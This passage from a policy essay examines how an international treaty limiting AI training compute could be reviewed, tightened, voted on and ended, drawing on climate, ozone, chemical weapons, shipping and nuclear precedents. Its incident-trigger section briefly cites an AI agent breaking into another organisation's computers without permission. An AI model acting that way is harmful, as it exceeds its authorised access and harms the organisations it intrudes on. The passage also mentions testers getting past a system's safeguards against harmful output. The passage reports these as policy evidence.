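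Changing the rule will be difficult. "You also need consensus to change consensus," Bowen said, according to National Herald's *COP31 deadlock renews calls to reform UN climate summit decision-making*. That is nearly true, although the convention allows three-quarters of those voting to adopt an amendment as a last resort. Papua New Guinea and Mexico proposed an amendment years ago that would introduce voting, but governments put it on hold again on the first day at Antalya, as Goodfellow notes in *The COP we need* (2026), and the Arab Group insisted that consensus was the only way forward. An AI treaty should therefore contain its voting rule from the start, because states that benefit from not having one will oppose adding it later.

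### What an AI agreement would gain and lose by voting

The UN's climate chief, Simon Stiell, defends consensus by pointing to the 2015 Paris Agreement, which he says helped cut projected warming this century from almost 5°C to 2.6°C. Consensus also makes a result harder to disown. A government that loses a vote can tell its parliament for years that others forced the result on it, but that claim is harder to make when every government had the chance to object and didn't.

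Voting is much faster than consensus. The chemical convention's procedure can settle a dispute in two days, while sponsors of the Ross Sea marine reserve needed four years to reach consensus.

It is harder to say whether outvoted states would leave. Russia stayed in the chemical weapons convention after 2018, perhaps because leaving would have looked like an admission of guilt and ended its say in later decisions. Japan left the whaling commission because membership kept it from whaling commercially and gave it little in return. A small country outvoted on a training limit would probably stay, as Russia did, because the limit would stop few of its training runs and staying might preserve its access to chips and technical help. The United States or China might leave, as Japan did, and the other would then have little reason to stay.

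That is a reason to seek consensus first, fall back on a two-thirds vote, and ensure that neither leading power can be outvoted on the limit itself. The wait before the vote should depend on the subject. A day, as in the Chemical Weapons Convention and MIRI's book draft, may be enough for diplomats to strike a bargain, but not for engineers to check a claim that training has become twice as efficient. Two weeks would be more sensible for ordinary changes, with one day for emergencies.

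The treaty should also define an objection, for example as a written statement that a delegation submits before the chair announces the result. Climate negotiators could tolerate the ambiguity at Cancún because compliance with the decisions depended mainly on goodwill. A binding limit on AI would stop companies from training models worth billions of dollars. If a chair declared the limit adopted while a delegate was trying to speak, the first company to face a penalty would argue in court that it had never been adopted.

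## Giving a review's decisions legal force

A company facing a fine for breaking a new training limit might also argue that the limit was never law, even if every delegate at the review conference had welcomed it. The company would be right about most review conferences. Parties to the NPT, for example, have consented to the treaty's text, and a review conference can examine how that text is operating but cannot change it.

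One of the thirteen steps agreed at the 2000 NPT review, for example, called for preserving and strengthening the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which had limited US and Soviet missile defences since 1972. The United States joined the consensus, then left the missile treaty two years later. Many governments were angry, but the United States had followed that treaty's exit clause and had not breached the NPT.

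Some decisions do have legal effects. In its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, described two ways this can happen. A treaty may let its parties create obligations by decision. Or a decision may record what the parties agree the treaty already means, and anyone interpreting the treaty must then take that agreement into account.

### Agreeing on what the treaty means

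The rule about agreed meanings comes from the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 agreement on how states make and interpret treaties. Under Article 31(3)(a), an interpreter must consider the treaty's wording and purpose together with any "subsequent agreement" between the parties about its interpretation.

According to the International Law Commission (2018), a body of lawyers whom the UN General Assembly elects to codify international law, a conference decision qualifies only if it expresses "agreement in substance" about the treaty's meaning. The Commission's conclusions, annexed to the UN General Assembly's *Subsequent agreements and subsequent practice in relation to the interpretation of treaties* (2019), require a common understanding that the parties are aware of and accept. This test applies whatever procedure the conference used, "including adoption by consensus".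 The Commission explains in its commentary that it added this phrase to dispel the idea that consensus always amounts to agreement in substance.

The commentary gives examples. In 1991 the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention agreed that its ban covers agents harmful to plants and animals as well as humans. In 2011 the parties to the Basel Convention on hazardous waste agreed how to count the ratifications that an amendment needed. Japan joined that consensus but had the meeting's report record that it accepted the method "only in this particular instance". In 2002 Australia formally objected to a set of principles on invasive species under the Convention on Biological Diversity, but the president declared them adopted, much as Espinosa did at Cancún in 2010.

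In the Commission's view, a text that one party rejects in substance does not count as an agreement between the parties about what the treaty means, whatever the chair declares. An interpreter may still use the text, but it has less authority. So a chair who overrules an objector to save a decision may remove much of the decision's legal effect.

Even a genuine agreement of this kind is not necessarily binding. An interpreter must take it into account, and its weight depends partly on how clear and specific it is. The Commission also presumes that parties who agree on an interpretation do not mean to amend the treaty. The parties can together replace a shared interpretation later, but good faith prevents one of them from simply disowning it.

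The International Court of Justice had already dealt with such claims in *Whaling in the Antarctic*, its 2014 judgment on Japan's research whaling. Australia argued that resolutions of the International Whaling Commission allowed researchers to kill whales only when no other method would do. The court disagreed for two reasons. The Commission had passed many of the resolutions without Japan's support, so they could not express an agreement between all the parties. In those it had passed by consensus, the Commission only asked governments to consider whether other methods were feasible.

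Japan still lost the case. The court held that members had a duty to cooperate with the whaling commission and so should give due regard to its recommendations. Japan could produce little evidence that it had studied non-lethal methods, and this counted against it when the court examined whether the hunt was really for research. A non-binding recommendation therefore made a practical difference, but its effect was limited because the delegates had worded it weakly.

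The 2025 climate opinion went further. The Paris Agreement commits its parties to hold warming well below 2°C and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C, but the court concluded from their later decisions that 1.5°C had become their agreed primary temperature goal. Columbia Law School's *From Sidelines to Center Stage* (2025) questions where interpretation ends and amendment begins, and criticizes the court for never explaining what "agreement in substance" requires. Governments sometimes let a text pass to avoid holding up everything else, and could then be bound by an interpretation they never fully endorsed.

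Giving consensus texts more legal weight makes consensus harder to reach, because delegates who know about the legal effect will be more careful about what they let through. The Columbia article predicts longer arguments over every word, and raises the possibility that future decisions will include a disclaimer that they do not express agreement in substance. Lucas Carlos Lima, an international lawyer, also expected states to argue about which agreed phrases were only political.

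Interpretation would be useful when a developer found a gap in an AI agreement's wording. Suppose a treaty banned training runs above 10²⁴ operations, and a company trained ten models with 2 × 10²³ operations each and then merged them into one. The parties could agree that this was a single run of 2 × 10²⁴ operations and therefore illegal, but they could not "interpret" 10²⁴ to mean 10²³. They also could not easily close the gap if the company's own government objected, because every party has to agree to an interpretation. To avoid later disputes, each decision should state whether the parties intend it as an interpretation of the treaty.

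### How the ozone treaty changes its limits

Parties can change a number in a treaty without a new round of ratifications only if the treaty gives them that power in advance. For example, Article 2(9) of the Montreal Protocol lets parties adjust the limits on chemicals that the protocol already controls.

At least every four years, the protocol's parties assess its controls with the help of expert panels on the science, the technology and the economics. A party can then propose an adjustment, which the secretariat must circulate at least six months before the meeting that will consider it. The parties must make every effort to reach consensus. If they fail, two-thirds of those voting can adopt the adjustment, provided that they include a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others. The UN then notifies every government, and the new limits normally take effect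 six months later. They bind all the parties without ratification, including those that voted against them. A party cannot opt out of an adjustment, and it must give a year's notice to leave the protocol.

The parties have used this power to tighten the rules substantially. In 1987 they agreed to halve their use of CFCs, the main ozone-depleting chemicals, by the end of the century. An adjustment in 1990 required a complete phase-out by 2000, and another in 1992 brought the date forward to 1996 for developed countries. Adjustments can also loosen the rules. In 2018 the parties permitted small continuing uses of some chemicals, for example in maintaining fire-protection equipment.

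Every adjustment so far has passed by consensus, so nobody knows how a major power would react to losing a vote on one. The possibility of a vote may have encouraged compromise, but the parties also had other reasons to agree. Chemical companies were developing substitutes, and a fund helped developing countries pay for the change. An AI company that had to cancel a large training run might have no good substitute for it.

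The power also covers only chemicals already on the list. Governments had to adopt an amendment in 2016 to control HFCs, which had replaced many ozone-depleting chemicals but warm the climate. The United States did not ratify the amendment until 2022. Similarly, a power in an AI treaty to adjust the limit on training would not cover the computing that companies use to run a finished model, even if that became the greater danger.

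The protocol's original voting rule may suit AI better than the present one. Until an amendment replaced that rule, the two-thirds majority had to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption of the controlled chemicals. A review of an AI agreement could likewise weigh votes by computing capacity. Suppose the United States had 60% of the world's AI chips, China 25% and everyone else 15%. If supporters of a cut needed half of the chips, the United States could block it alone, but China could not. If they needed 80%, either country could block it, but the other states' combined share of chips would be too small to do so.

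Such a rule would protect both leading powers without naming them, and a country would lose its protection if its share fell far enough. Governments would also have to declare their chips to have them counted. But the rule would reward a country for building more data centres, an odd incentive in a treaty meant to restrain AI development.

### Changing the lists in the chemical weapons treaty

The Chemical Weapons Convention has annexes that list the chemicals its parties must declare and open to inspection. Article XV allows the parties to change an annex without ratification if the change is purely technical or administrative, and treats every change to the lists of chemicals this way.

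Any party can propose a change. The head of the OPCW has 60 days to assess its consequences, and the 41-member executive council makes a recommendation within 90 days of receiving the proposal. The parties then have another 90 days to object. If the council favours the change and nobody objects, it passes. If a party objects, the proposal goes to the next annual conference, which can vote if it cannot reach consensus. Under MIRI's book draft, an objection would block the change. An approved change normally binds every party 180 days after the head of the OPCW notifies them.

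The parties first changed the lists this way in 2019. The previous year, attackers in Salisbury, England, had used a Novichok nerve agent against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of Novichok chemicals to the most tightly controlled list, and the council recommended this in January 2019. Russia, which Britain blamed for the attack, objected within the 90 days. It had also submitted its own longer list, which the council did not recommend. Russia later dropped a disputed group of chemicals from its proposal, and in November the conference adopted both proposals by consensus. The changes took effect in June 2020.

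Russia could delay the first proposal but could not block it alone, which gave it a reason to bargain. The other states also accommodated Russia's proposal, so they did not need a vote. But the stakes were lower than they would be for a limit on AI. The convention already banned the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, listed or not, so the additions mainly affected what governments had to declare and what inspectors could check.

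The convention's drafters also kept sensitive subjects out of this procedure. The parties need a formal amendment to change the rules for challenge inspections, in which one party requests a short-notice inspection of a site where it suspects another of cheating. Negotiators of an AI treaty could make the same exception for inspections of military data centres.

### The shipping vote of 2025

Governments have gone furthest in treating silence as consent at the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency where they regulate shipping. Under the 1960 treaty on safety at sea, two-thirds of the parties had to accept an amendment before it took effect, and several sets of amendments never received enough acceptances. The 1974 version therefore introduced tacit acceptance, which counts a party's silence as consent.

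Under MARPOL, the main treaty on pollution from ships, two-thirds of the parties voting can adopt a change to an annex. Parties then have at least ten months to object. The change fails only if a third of the parties object, or if the objecting parties' fleets make up half of the world's tonnage. Otherwise it takes effect six months after that period ends. A party can exempt itself by declaring in time that it does not accept the change, but its ships may still have to meet the new standard in other countries' ports.

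In April 2025, IMO members approved a draft Net-Zero Framework by 63 votes to 16, with 24 abstentions. It would limit greenhouse gas emissions from ships' fuel and charge ships that exceeded the limit. Members planned to adopt it that October, and tacit acceptance would then have brought it into force in 2027. But the United States had strongly rejected any UN scheme that collected money, according to the shipowners' association BIMCO (2025). At the October session, the US delegation warned that states supporting the framework could face sanctions (Kühl, 2025, *IMO’s MEPC’s Extraordinary Session and the delay of the Net-Zero Framework*). Saudi Arabia and other oil producers first attacked the framework's content and then turned to procedure.

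On the last day, members voted by 57 to 49 to adjourn for a year, with 21 abstentions and eight delegations absent, according to CIMAC's *Extraordinary IMO MEPC meeting fails to adopt Net Zero Framework* (2025). CIMAC says Saudi Arabia made the motion, but Lamart, Nicholls and Campbell (2025) report that Singapore proposed the delay and Saudi Arabia asked for a vote on it. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year the Net-Zero Framework* (2025) describes the US government as celebrating a "win". The adjournment also delayed other business, including a new area in the North Atlantic with stricter limits on air pollution, according to Seas At Risk's *A year's delay for shipping's decarbonisation* (2025).

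The IMO's Secretary-General, Arsenio Dominguez, insisted that the framework was "very much alive" because members had approved it, though they had not adopted it (Riviera, *International community falls short of adopting landmark rules to cut shipping emissions*, 2025). The IMO (2025) announced that members would work towards consensus and reconvene after 12 months. On that timetable, the rules could take effect on 1 March 2028 at the earliest, according to DNV's *Decision on the IMO Net-Zero Framework delayed for one year* (2025). It is unconfirmed whether members have since adopted the framework.

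Sceptics of majority voting can fairly cite this case. The United States had no veto, but it and its allies stopped a measure that most voting members had supported six months earlier. They needed only a simple majority to postpone the decision, although adopting the measure required two-thirds. They did not have to gather objections from a third of the parties, because the objection period begins only after adoption.

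But under strict consensus, any one of the 16 opponents could have blocked the draft in April. The threat of sanctions may explain only part of the change. Some governments probably also worried about the scheme's cost, and the vote count does not show how much of the change came from that worry and how much from fear of the United States.

An AI treaty could close the procedural gap by requiring a two-thirds majority of those voting to postpone a scheduled decision. It could also set a date for the vote, as the NPT's parties did in 1995. Neither rule would secure the adoption of a proposal that had lost its support. In London, only 49 of the 106 delegations that voted for or against the adjournment opposed it, so the framework might well have failed anyway.

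Opting out would be a more serious problem for AI than for shipping, because a company can train a model without needing a foreign port. An AI treaty should therefore not let states opt out of its training limit, though it might let them opt out of minor reporting rules.

### The objection from domestic law

A government may accept a binding decision abroad that its own courts will not enforce. This happened in the United States in *NRDC v. EPA*, which a federal appeals court decided in 2006. The Montreal Protocol required developed countries to stop producing the pesticide methyl bromide by 2005, except for uses that the parties agreed were critical. The parties approved an amount for the United States, with conditions about using existing stocks first. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, sued the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), arguing that the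 agency had allowed more new production than the parties' decisions permitted.

The court ruled that American courts could not enforce the decisions as law. The parties had made them after the United States ratified the protocol, and Congress had not turned them into domestic law. The court reasoned that if such decisions automatically became American law, an international body would in effect be legislating for the United States, which would raise serious constitutional problems.

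The case concerned decisions about exemptions rather than adjustments. The protocol expressly makes adjustments binding, and Congress had also prepared for them. Since 1990 the Clean Air Act has required the EPA to speed up its phase-out of a chemical if the protocol's timetable becomes faster. American companies therefore obey an American regulation, made under a law Congress passed, even though the new date comes from an international meeting. Similarly, since 2015 British ministers have been able to write shipping regulations that refer to an international agreement as modified from time to time, so that later changes apply automatically.

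Under the Vienna Convention, a state cannot use its domestic law to excuse a breach of a treaty. If an American court refused to enforce a lower training limit, the United States would therefore be in breach. But the other parties would care more about stopping a training run over the limit than about being legally in the right, so they should ask to see the necessary domestic laws before the treaty takes effect.

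A member of Congress might also reasonably refuse, on principle, to let other countries set the limits on AI companies each year. Legislators answer to voters, who cannot remove the foreign governments on an AI council. AI companies also matter far more to the American economy than methyl bromide did, and their models increasingly matter to national security.

Legislators could meet part of this objection by approving a range of limits in advance. For example, Congress might direct an agency to adopt any training limit that the treaty council set between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, while a limit outside that range would need a new law. The law would have to give this instruction explicitly, because the US Supreme Court has held since 2022 that agencies need clear authority from Congress for decisions of vast economic importance. Delegation can avoid repeated ratifications, but a later Congress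 could still repeal the law.

### What an AI treaty could delegate

The older treaties suggest giving a review body different powers over different subjects, each with its own limits.

| Matter | Procedure | Limit on the power |
|---|---|---|
| How to count operations on a new type of chip | Annex change, with time for parties to object | Cannot legalise a training run that the treaty bans |
| Which chips owners must register | Annex change, with time for parties to object | Covers only chips above a performance level set in the treaty |
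| Lowering the training limit | Adjustment by vote, which either leading power can block | No larger than the measured gain in training efficiency, and never below a fixed floor |
| Raising the training limit | Consensus, except to reverse a recent cut | No power to raise it by vote otherwise |
| Meaning of terms such as "training run" | Agreed interpretation | Cannot change a number |
| Inspecting a new kind of site | Amendment and ratification | No delegated power |

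The pace of AI progress is a reason to make some of these procedures faster than the older ones. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed for a given capability fall by a factor of three each year. At that rate, developers could do 1.7 times as much with the same number of operations after six months, the usual notice for an ozone adjustment, and 4.3 times as much after 16 months, the minimum for a MARPOL change. An AI treaty might therefore give only 30 days' notice of a new training limit, if national regulators have already written the rules for applying it.

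A floor reassures legislatures, but the council's delegated power runs out once the limit reaches it. With a limit of 10²⁴ operations and a floor of 10²², the council could lower the limit to offset a threefold yearly gain in efficiency for a little over four years. Lowering the floor by another factor of ten would add about two years, but would also let the council restrict smaller companies and university laboratories. Legislatures may prefer to approve a narrow range and vote again before the council reaches the floor. In that case, either leading power could end the cuts by not holding the vote.

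## Setting the interval between reviews, and what applies if one fails

An unchanged training limit gets looser as training methods improve. How often governments need to review it depends mostly on how fast this happens, and estimates differ widely.

### What a missed review costs

If better methods cut the computing needed for a given capability by a factor of g each year, then after t years a developer at an unchanged limit can achieve what would have taken g^t times as much computing on the treaty's first day. Researchers call this larger amount effective compute. The table applies the formula to a hypothetical limit of 10²⁵ operations.

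| Years without a change | g = 3 | g = 6 | g = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 times (3 × 10²⁵) | 6 times (6 × 10²⁵) | 10 times (10²⁶) |
| 3 | 27 times (2.7 × 10²⁶) | 216 times (2.2 × 10²⁷) | 1,000 times (10²⁸) |
| 5 | 243 times (2.4 × 10²⁷) | 7,776 times (7.8 × 10²⁸) | 100,000 times (10³⁰) |

The figure of six comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They used results from 38 tests to place 179 AI models on a single scale of capability. Some of the models belong to families that Meta trained with the same methods at different sizes, which shows how much capability extra computing buys. The scores of leading models rose by 0.297 points a year more than their extra computing could explain. To get that gain from computing alone, a developer would need

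e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6

times as much, where 0.168 is the number of points a model gains when its computing grows by a factor of e (about 2.7). The answer depends heavily on the choice of family. One gives 4 and another gives 20, and the full range runs from 1, meaning no progress at all, to 50.

Other recent estimates are higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an informal article from the research group where Ho works, gives a best guess of 10, with an 80% chance that the figure is between 2 and 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates 16 to 60 for 2023 to 2025, compared with 3 in the standard study of 2012 to 2023. But MIRI measured how quickly developers learn to match existing models with less compute. They can do this partly by distillation, which trains a new model on a larger model's outputs and does not take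 developers beyond the best existing models. The highest figures therefore probably overstate how much a developer at the limit could improve on those models.

A 216-fold rise in effective compute also doesn't make a model 216 times as dangerous. On the scale that Ho and colleagues use, capability at a fixed amount of computing rises by about 0.3 points a year, a little over half as fast as the best models have recently improved. Three years at that rate would add up to roughly the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4o (2024) and GPT-5 (2025). If this estimate is right, an unchanged limit would slow AI progress by slightly less than half.

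### Slowing the research as well

The research ban that Scher and colleagues propose would lower g. If it cut g from 6 to 1.5, effective compute would grow 3.4-fold in three years instead of 216-fold. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) thinks governments would probably need some restrictions of this kind to restrain AI for more than a few months. He suggests tracking researchers and interviewing them regularly about their work. Few people can currently advance frontier AI, so other states might notice if a government recruited many of them into a secret programme. Interviews would be much less useful if AI systems did the research.

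Even without a research ban, a limit might also slow progress, because some methods help large training runs much more than small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, reports that the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Much of the measured progress may therefore have come from applying a few good ideas at ever larger scales, and a limit would stop that growth in scale. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) likewise predicts that research effort will bring smaller gains when computing is fixed or growing slowly.

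But Gundlach and colleagues ran only small experiments and extrapolated by about five orders of magnitude. Epoch AI also notes that models recently improved for a year without much growth in training compute, probably because of better data. So a limit would probably lower g, but nobody knows by how much, and negotiators should not rely on that reduction.

### The shrinking time to react

An outdated limit is a problem even if everyone complies. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) describes a separate problem with secret programmes. In Gan's model, two countries pause AI development but keep installing chips, and one country is six months behind the other. If the country that is behind secretly resumed work on the first day, it would need 12 months to catch up. If it resumed after two years, it would need only 5.7 months because it would have far more chips. The visible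 gap between the countries would be the same, but the leader would have less than half the time to discover the programme and respond.

The parties can respond by monitoring each other more closely, but neither will pay more for monitoring than it gains from the agreement. In Gan's main example, monitoring becomes too expensive after 18.9 months. Halving its cost extends the limit to 31.8 months, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. If the two countries have equal computing power but one is still six months behind, no agreement works even at the original cost.

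Gan chose the inputs for illustration, including the assumption that computing power doubles every six months, so the exact dates mean little, but the mechanism still matters for reviews. In Gan's example, if the parties set monitoring at the lowest level that deters cheating on the first day and never change it, the chance of detecting a secret programme in time falls from 32% to 20% within 18 months. A review therefore has to update the inspections as well as the limit, and a first review after three years could come too late.

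### How often to meet

With reviews on a fixed schedule, nobody has to accuse anyone to get a meeting, and companies can plan around the dates. A five-year interval suits a treaty such as the NPT, whose main duties do not go out of date. For a training limit, even the three-year interval in MIRI's drafts would be too long if the council made no changes between reviews.

A failed review would do much less harm if reviews were annual. After one failure, the limit would stay unchanged for two years and allow 9 times the original effective compute with g at 3, or 36 times with g at 6. On a three-year cycle, these figures would reach 27 and 216 before each meeting even if every review succeeded. Maggi and Morelli's model suggests that frequent meetings can also make governments more willing to accept a lost vote. But delegates may not have time to prepare anything ambitious between annual meetings,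 so they might update the numbers each year and examine the whole treaty less often.

Technical staff could prepare the annual update by measuring how much more efficient training had become. But a government that wanted a small cut could cite the model family with a yearly gain of 4, and one that wanted a deep cut could cite the family with a gain of 20. Negotiators should therefore choose the tests, the models and the formula before anyone knows whom each choice will help.

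A serious incident could also trigger a review. The trigger would have to be defined narrowly, since one database recorded 370 AI incidents in 2025. It might cover an AI agent that breaks into another organisation's computers without permission, as happened to Hugging Face in 2026. An incident gets governments' attention, but only after the harm has happened. A state that feared tighter rules would also have a reason to hide incidents, and one that wanted tighter rules might exaggerate them.

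Capability tests might give an earlier warning. Ho and colleagues simulated a sudden doubling in the pace of AI progress. When all models sped up, their method usually detected the change within two or three months, but when the pace did not change, it raised a false alarm in 38% of cases on average. In real data, they found progress sped up by a factor of 1.95 in 2024, just short of the twofold rise they were looking for. If a treaty had used that threshold, delegates could have spent months arguing over whether the pace had reached it.

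A capability trigger should only bring the next meeting forward. A false alarm would then take up a few days of diplomats' time. If the trigger changed the limit automatically, a false alarm could halt expensive training runs.

### Who gains from each default

The default is what applies if a review ends without a decision. It affects the bargaining even when delegates reach agreement, because a government that finds the default acceptable has little reason to make concessions.

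| Default | Position after three years without a decision, if g is 3 | Who can afford to wait |
|---|---|---|
| The old limit stays | The limit allows 27 times the original effective compute | States that want looser limits |
| The agreement expires | There is no limit | States that expect to do well in an open race |
| The limit falls threefold each year | The limit is as strict as on the first day | States that want tight limits |

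If the old limit stays in force after a failed review, a government whose companies want more freedom can block a stricter one just by continuing to ask for further study. If the agreement expires instead, a country that is ahead or less worried about the dangers has an advantage, because it can threaten to let the agreement lapse unless the others accept a higher limit. That threat is weak if both leading powers fear an unrestricted race.

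Scheduled cuts put pressure on states that want looser limits, because they have to persuade everyone else before the next cut. A cautious state can block relief or demand something in return for it. Under the 1987 Montreal Protocol, the final step, halving the use of CFCs, would take effect unless two-thirds of the parties voting, representing two-thirds of consumption, decided otherwise. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran used a similar default to bring back sanctions.

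Nobody can be sure that a threefold cut each year would be the right size. The next table compares it with an unchanged limit at different values of g. It shows effective compute after three years as a multiple of its first-day level.

| Actual yearly gain (g) | Limit never changes | Limit falls threefold each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 8 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 27 | 1 |
| 6 | 216 | 8 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 37 |

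The schedule keeps the limit closer to its original strictness in every row except the first, where it makes the limit 27 times stricter for no reason. To guard against this, the parties could allow a two-thirds vote that includes both leading powers to postpone a cut for a year if the staff measured a smaller gain than expected.

Scheduled cuts also make it harder for a leading power to block every reduction, because it would have accepted the schedule when it joined, and its legislature could approve the whole timetable at once. But governments would then have to argue over the cuts in the founding negotiations, where one may refuse to accept cuts whose effects it cannot foresee.

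### Finke's plan for ending an agreement

Most proposals for limiting AI include little detail on how the limits should end. Lennart Finke, a researcher at ETH Zürich and Harvard, examines this question for a limit on training compute in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, a workshop paper from July 2026, beginning with earlier treaties.

| Treaty | Duration | Notice a state must give to leave | Departures |
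|---|---|---|---|
| START, on US and Soviet nuclear forces (1991) | 15 years, then five-year extensions | 6 months | None |
| New START (2010) | 10 years, plus up to five more | 3 months | None, but Russia suspended its participation in 2023 |
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | At least until the end of 1936 | 2 years | Japan gave notice in 1934 |
| NPT (1968) | 25 years, then indefinite | 3 months | North Korea, though many states dispute it |
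| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) | Unlimited | 12 months | None |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | Unlimited | 6 months | United States, 2002 |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Unlimited | 3 months | None |
| Paris Agreement (2015) | Unlimited | 1 year, after the first three years | United States, twice |
| Vienna Convention and Montreal Protocol, on ozone (1985, 1987) | Unlimited | 1 year, after the first four years | None |

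(Finke gives the NPT's notice period as six months, but Article X of the treaty sets it at three.) None of these treaties defines a point at which its purpose is fulfilled and the restrictions end. They mostly deal with a single state that wants to leave.

Finke therefore compares possible conditions for relaxing the limit on four criteria. Accuracy is whether meeting a condition would show that the danger had really fallen, even if companies tried to game the condition. Verifiability is whether everyone could tell when developers had met it. Sovereignty is how much freedom a state would keep to act on its own changing view of the risk. Precedent is whether similar conditions have worked in other treaties. Finke ranks accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent, assuming that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s.

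| Condition for relaxing the limit | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Extraordinary events that let a state withdraw | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A joint global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
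| Progress in safety research and society's readiness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Leaving the conditions to be agreed later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

These are one researcher's judgements, and some are debatable. The medium accuracy rating for an absence of incidents seems generous, because Finke also says that a good record with limited systems may reveal little about more powerful ones.

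Progress in safety and readiness is the only condition rated high for accuracy, but it is hard to define. A treaty could require an AI system that withstands attempts to make it produce harmful material. Finke describes a system that testers attacked for about 3,000 hours without finding a method that worked on all ten test cases. When its developers opened the test to the public, several people found such methods within five days. A treaty that relied on the first test would have relaxed its limit too soon.

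Nobody can yet write a good condition, so Finke recommends giving the task to a new organisation. The limit would apply for five years while the organisation drafted the conditions, which would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe damage to society. The parties would then have to approve them. If they did not, they could agree to extend the treaty by two years or end it. In extraordinary circumstances, a party could withdraw on four months' notice.

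Finke bases the four-month notice period on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement buys enough chips to match the signatories and starts building a data centre. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, so a signatory could leave in time to stay ahead. About 28% of the 86 international agreements in an earlier study had notice periods of four months or less. If no outside country could catch up, Finke would leave out the right to withdraw.

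Four months is long enough to respond to an outsider, but it may be too little warning when a member state leaves, because its government could buy chips and build data centres first and give notice only when it was ready to train. The stricter exit rules in MIRI's drafts, which require 12 months' notice, address this but make joining riskier.

The plan's bigger weakness is that it focuses on relaxing the limit and has no procedure for tightening it. Finke recognises that AI would keep improving under a fixed limit. By the end of the five years, the limit would allow 243 times the original effective compute if g is 3, and 7,776 times if g is 6. Developers might build the systems the safety conditions were meant to cover before the parties agreed on those conditions. The plan would work better with annual cuts to the limit during the five years.

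### New START as a test

New START had a similar structure. It limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers each. It ran for ten years and could be extended once, by up to five. The two governments agreed to the full extension in early 2021, days before the treaty was due to expire, but did not negotiate a successor during the extra five years.

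Russia stopped allowing inspections and exchanging data in 2023, although both sides said they were still observing the treaty's limits. In September 2025 President Putin offered to keep to the limits for another year. President Trump called this a good idea, but a Putin adviser quoted in WHEE's *US-Russia nuclear arms treaty expires as Trump looks to include China* said the US government never formally replied. In January 2026 Trump told the New York Times, "If it expires, it expires" (Salon's *We're at risk of an arms race* (2026)), and the treaty expired on 5 February.

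The US government had a serious argument for letting New START lapse. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's arms control chief, said that a treaty with Russia alone no longer made sense because China was expanding its arsenal without limits and Russia had many short-range weapons that the treaty did not cover (Fox News' *No limits, no inspections*). China refused to join talks because its arsenal was much smaller, and Russia wanted Britain and France included. Russia's envoy in Geneva instead claimed to the state outlet Sputnik that the United States wanted to be free to build up its own forces (Sputnik's *New START Treaty Not Extended* (2026)).

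No replacement quickly followed when the treaty expired. The day after it expired, Africanews' *US, Russia Seek New Arms Talks as Last Nuclear Pact Expires* (2026) reported that the two sides had agreed that they needed to start talks quickly. Lewis and Stein's *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026) mentioned reports of an informal understanding to do nothing drastic for six months. In late September the Kremlin was still complaining that talks should have begun "yesterday", according to DeCamp's *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (2026).

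All this counts against relying on Finke's two-year extension. It might only postpone the same disagreement, as the 2021 extension did. The parties would also have to agree to it, and if they decided by consensus, one government could let the agreement lapse by doing nothing. With a default that kept New START's limits in force, the United States would have had to withdraw formally to end them. It might well have done so, since it left the missile defence treaty in 2002. But a formal exit requires three months' notice and a public explanation, which would have given allies and Congress a chance to object.

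New START should also have been easier to renew than a limit on AI training, because a cap of 1,550 warheads meant much the same in 2026 as in 2011. The two governments could have kept that number, whereas the parties to an AI agreement would have to agree on a new one.

### Does an expiry date force agreement?

A deadline sometimes produces agreement. START expired in December 2009, and the American and Russian presidents signed New START four months later. The NPT's 1995 deadline also produced a decision, although that decision needed only a majority. A deadline seems to work when every government that can block a deal prefers a compromise to no agreement. That was true of the United States and Russia in 2010 but apparently not in 2026.

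A known end date also gives states time to prepare. Japanese designers were working on battleships far above the Washington treaty's size limit before the treaty lapsed at the end of 1936, and Japan began building the first of them, the Yamato, in 1937. Finke expects AI developers to act similarly if they are confident that an agreement will not be renewed. They could build data centres, collect data and stockpile chips without breaking a limit on training. If every year a country's stock of chips doubled and training became three times as efficient, the largest run it could start after five years would have nearly 7,800 times the effective compute of the largest it could start at the beginning.

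A fixed end date can help in one respect. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, wants to delay superintelligence until 2040 (Axios' *First look* (2026)), and its plan includes a pause that starts in 2035 and ends on a set date. In Gan's model, a country has less reason to restart secretly near the end of such a pause because it can't catch up before everyone else is free to resume, though it might still cheat to get a head start.

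The parties could keep some of this benefit without letting all the restrictions end at once. They could schedule the first increase in the limit for a set year, if developers had met agreed safety tests, and raise it in steps after that. If the parties could not agree on the tests, the treaty would stay in force and the yearly cuts would continue. Governments that wanted to resume faster development would have a strong reason to help write tests that the others could accept.

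## Finding a breach and answering it when the accused state objects

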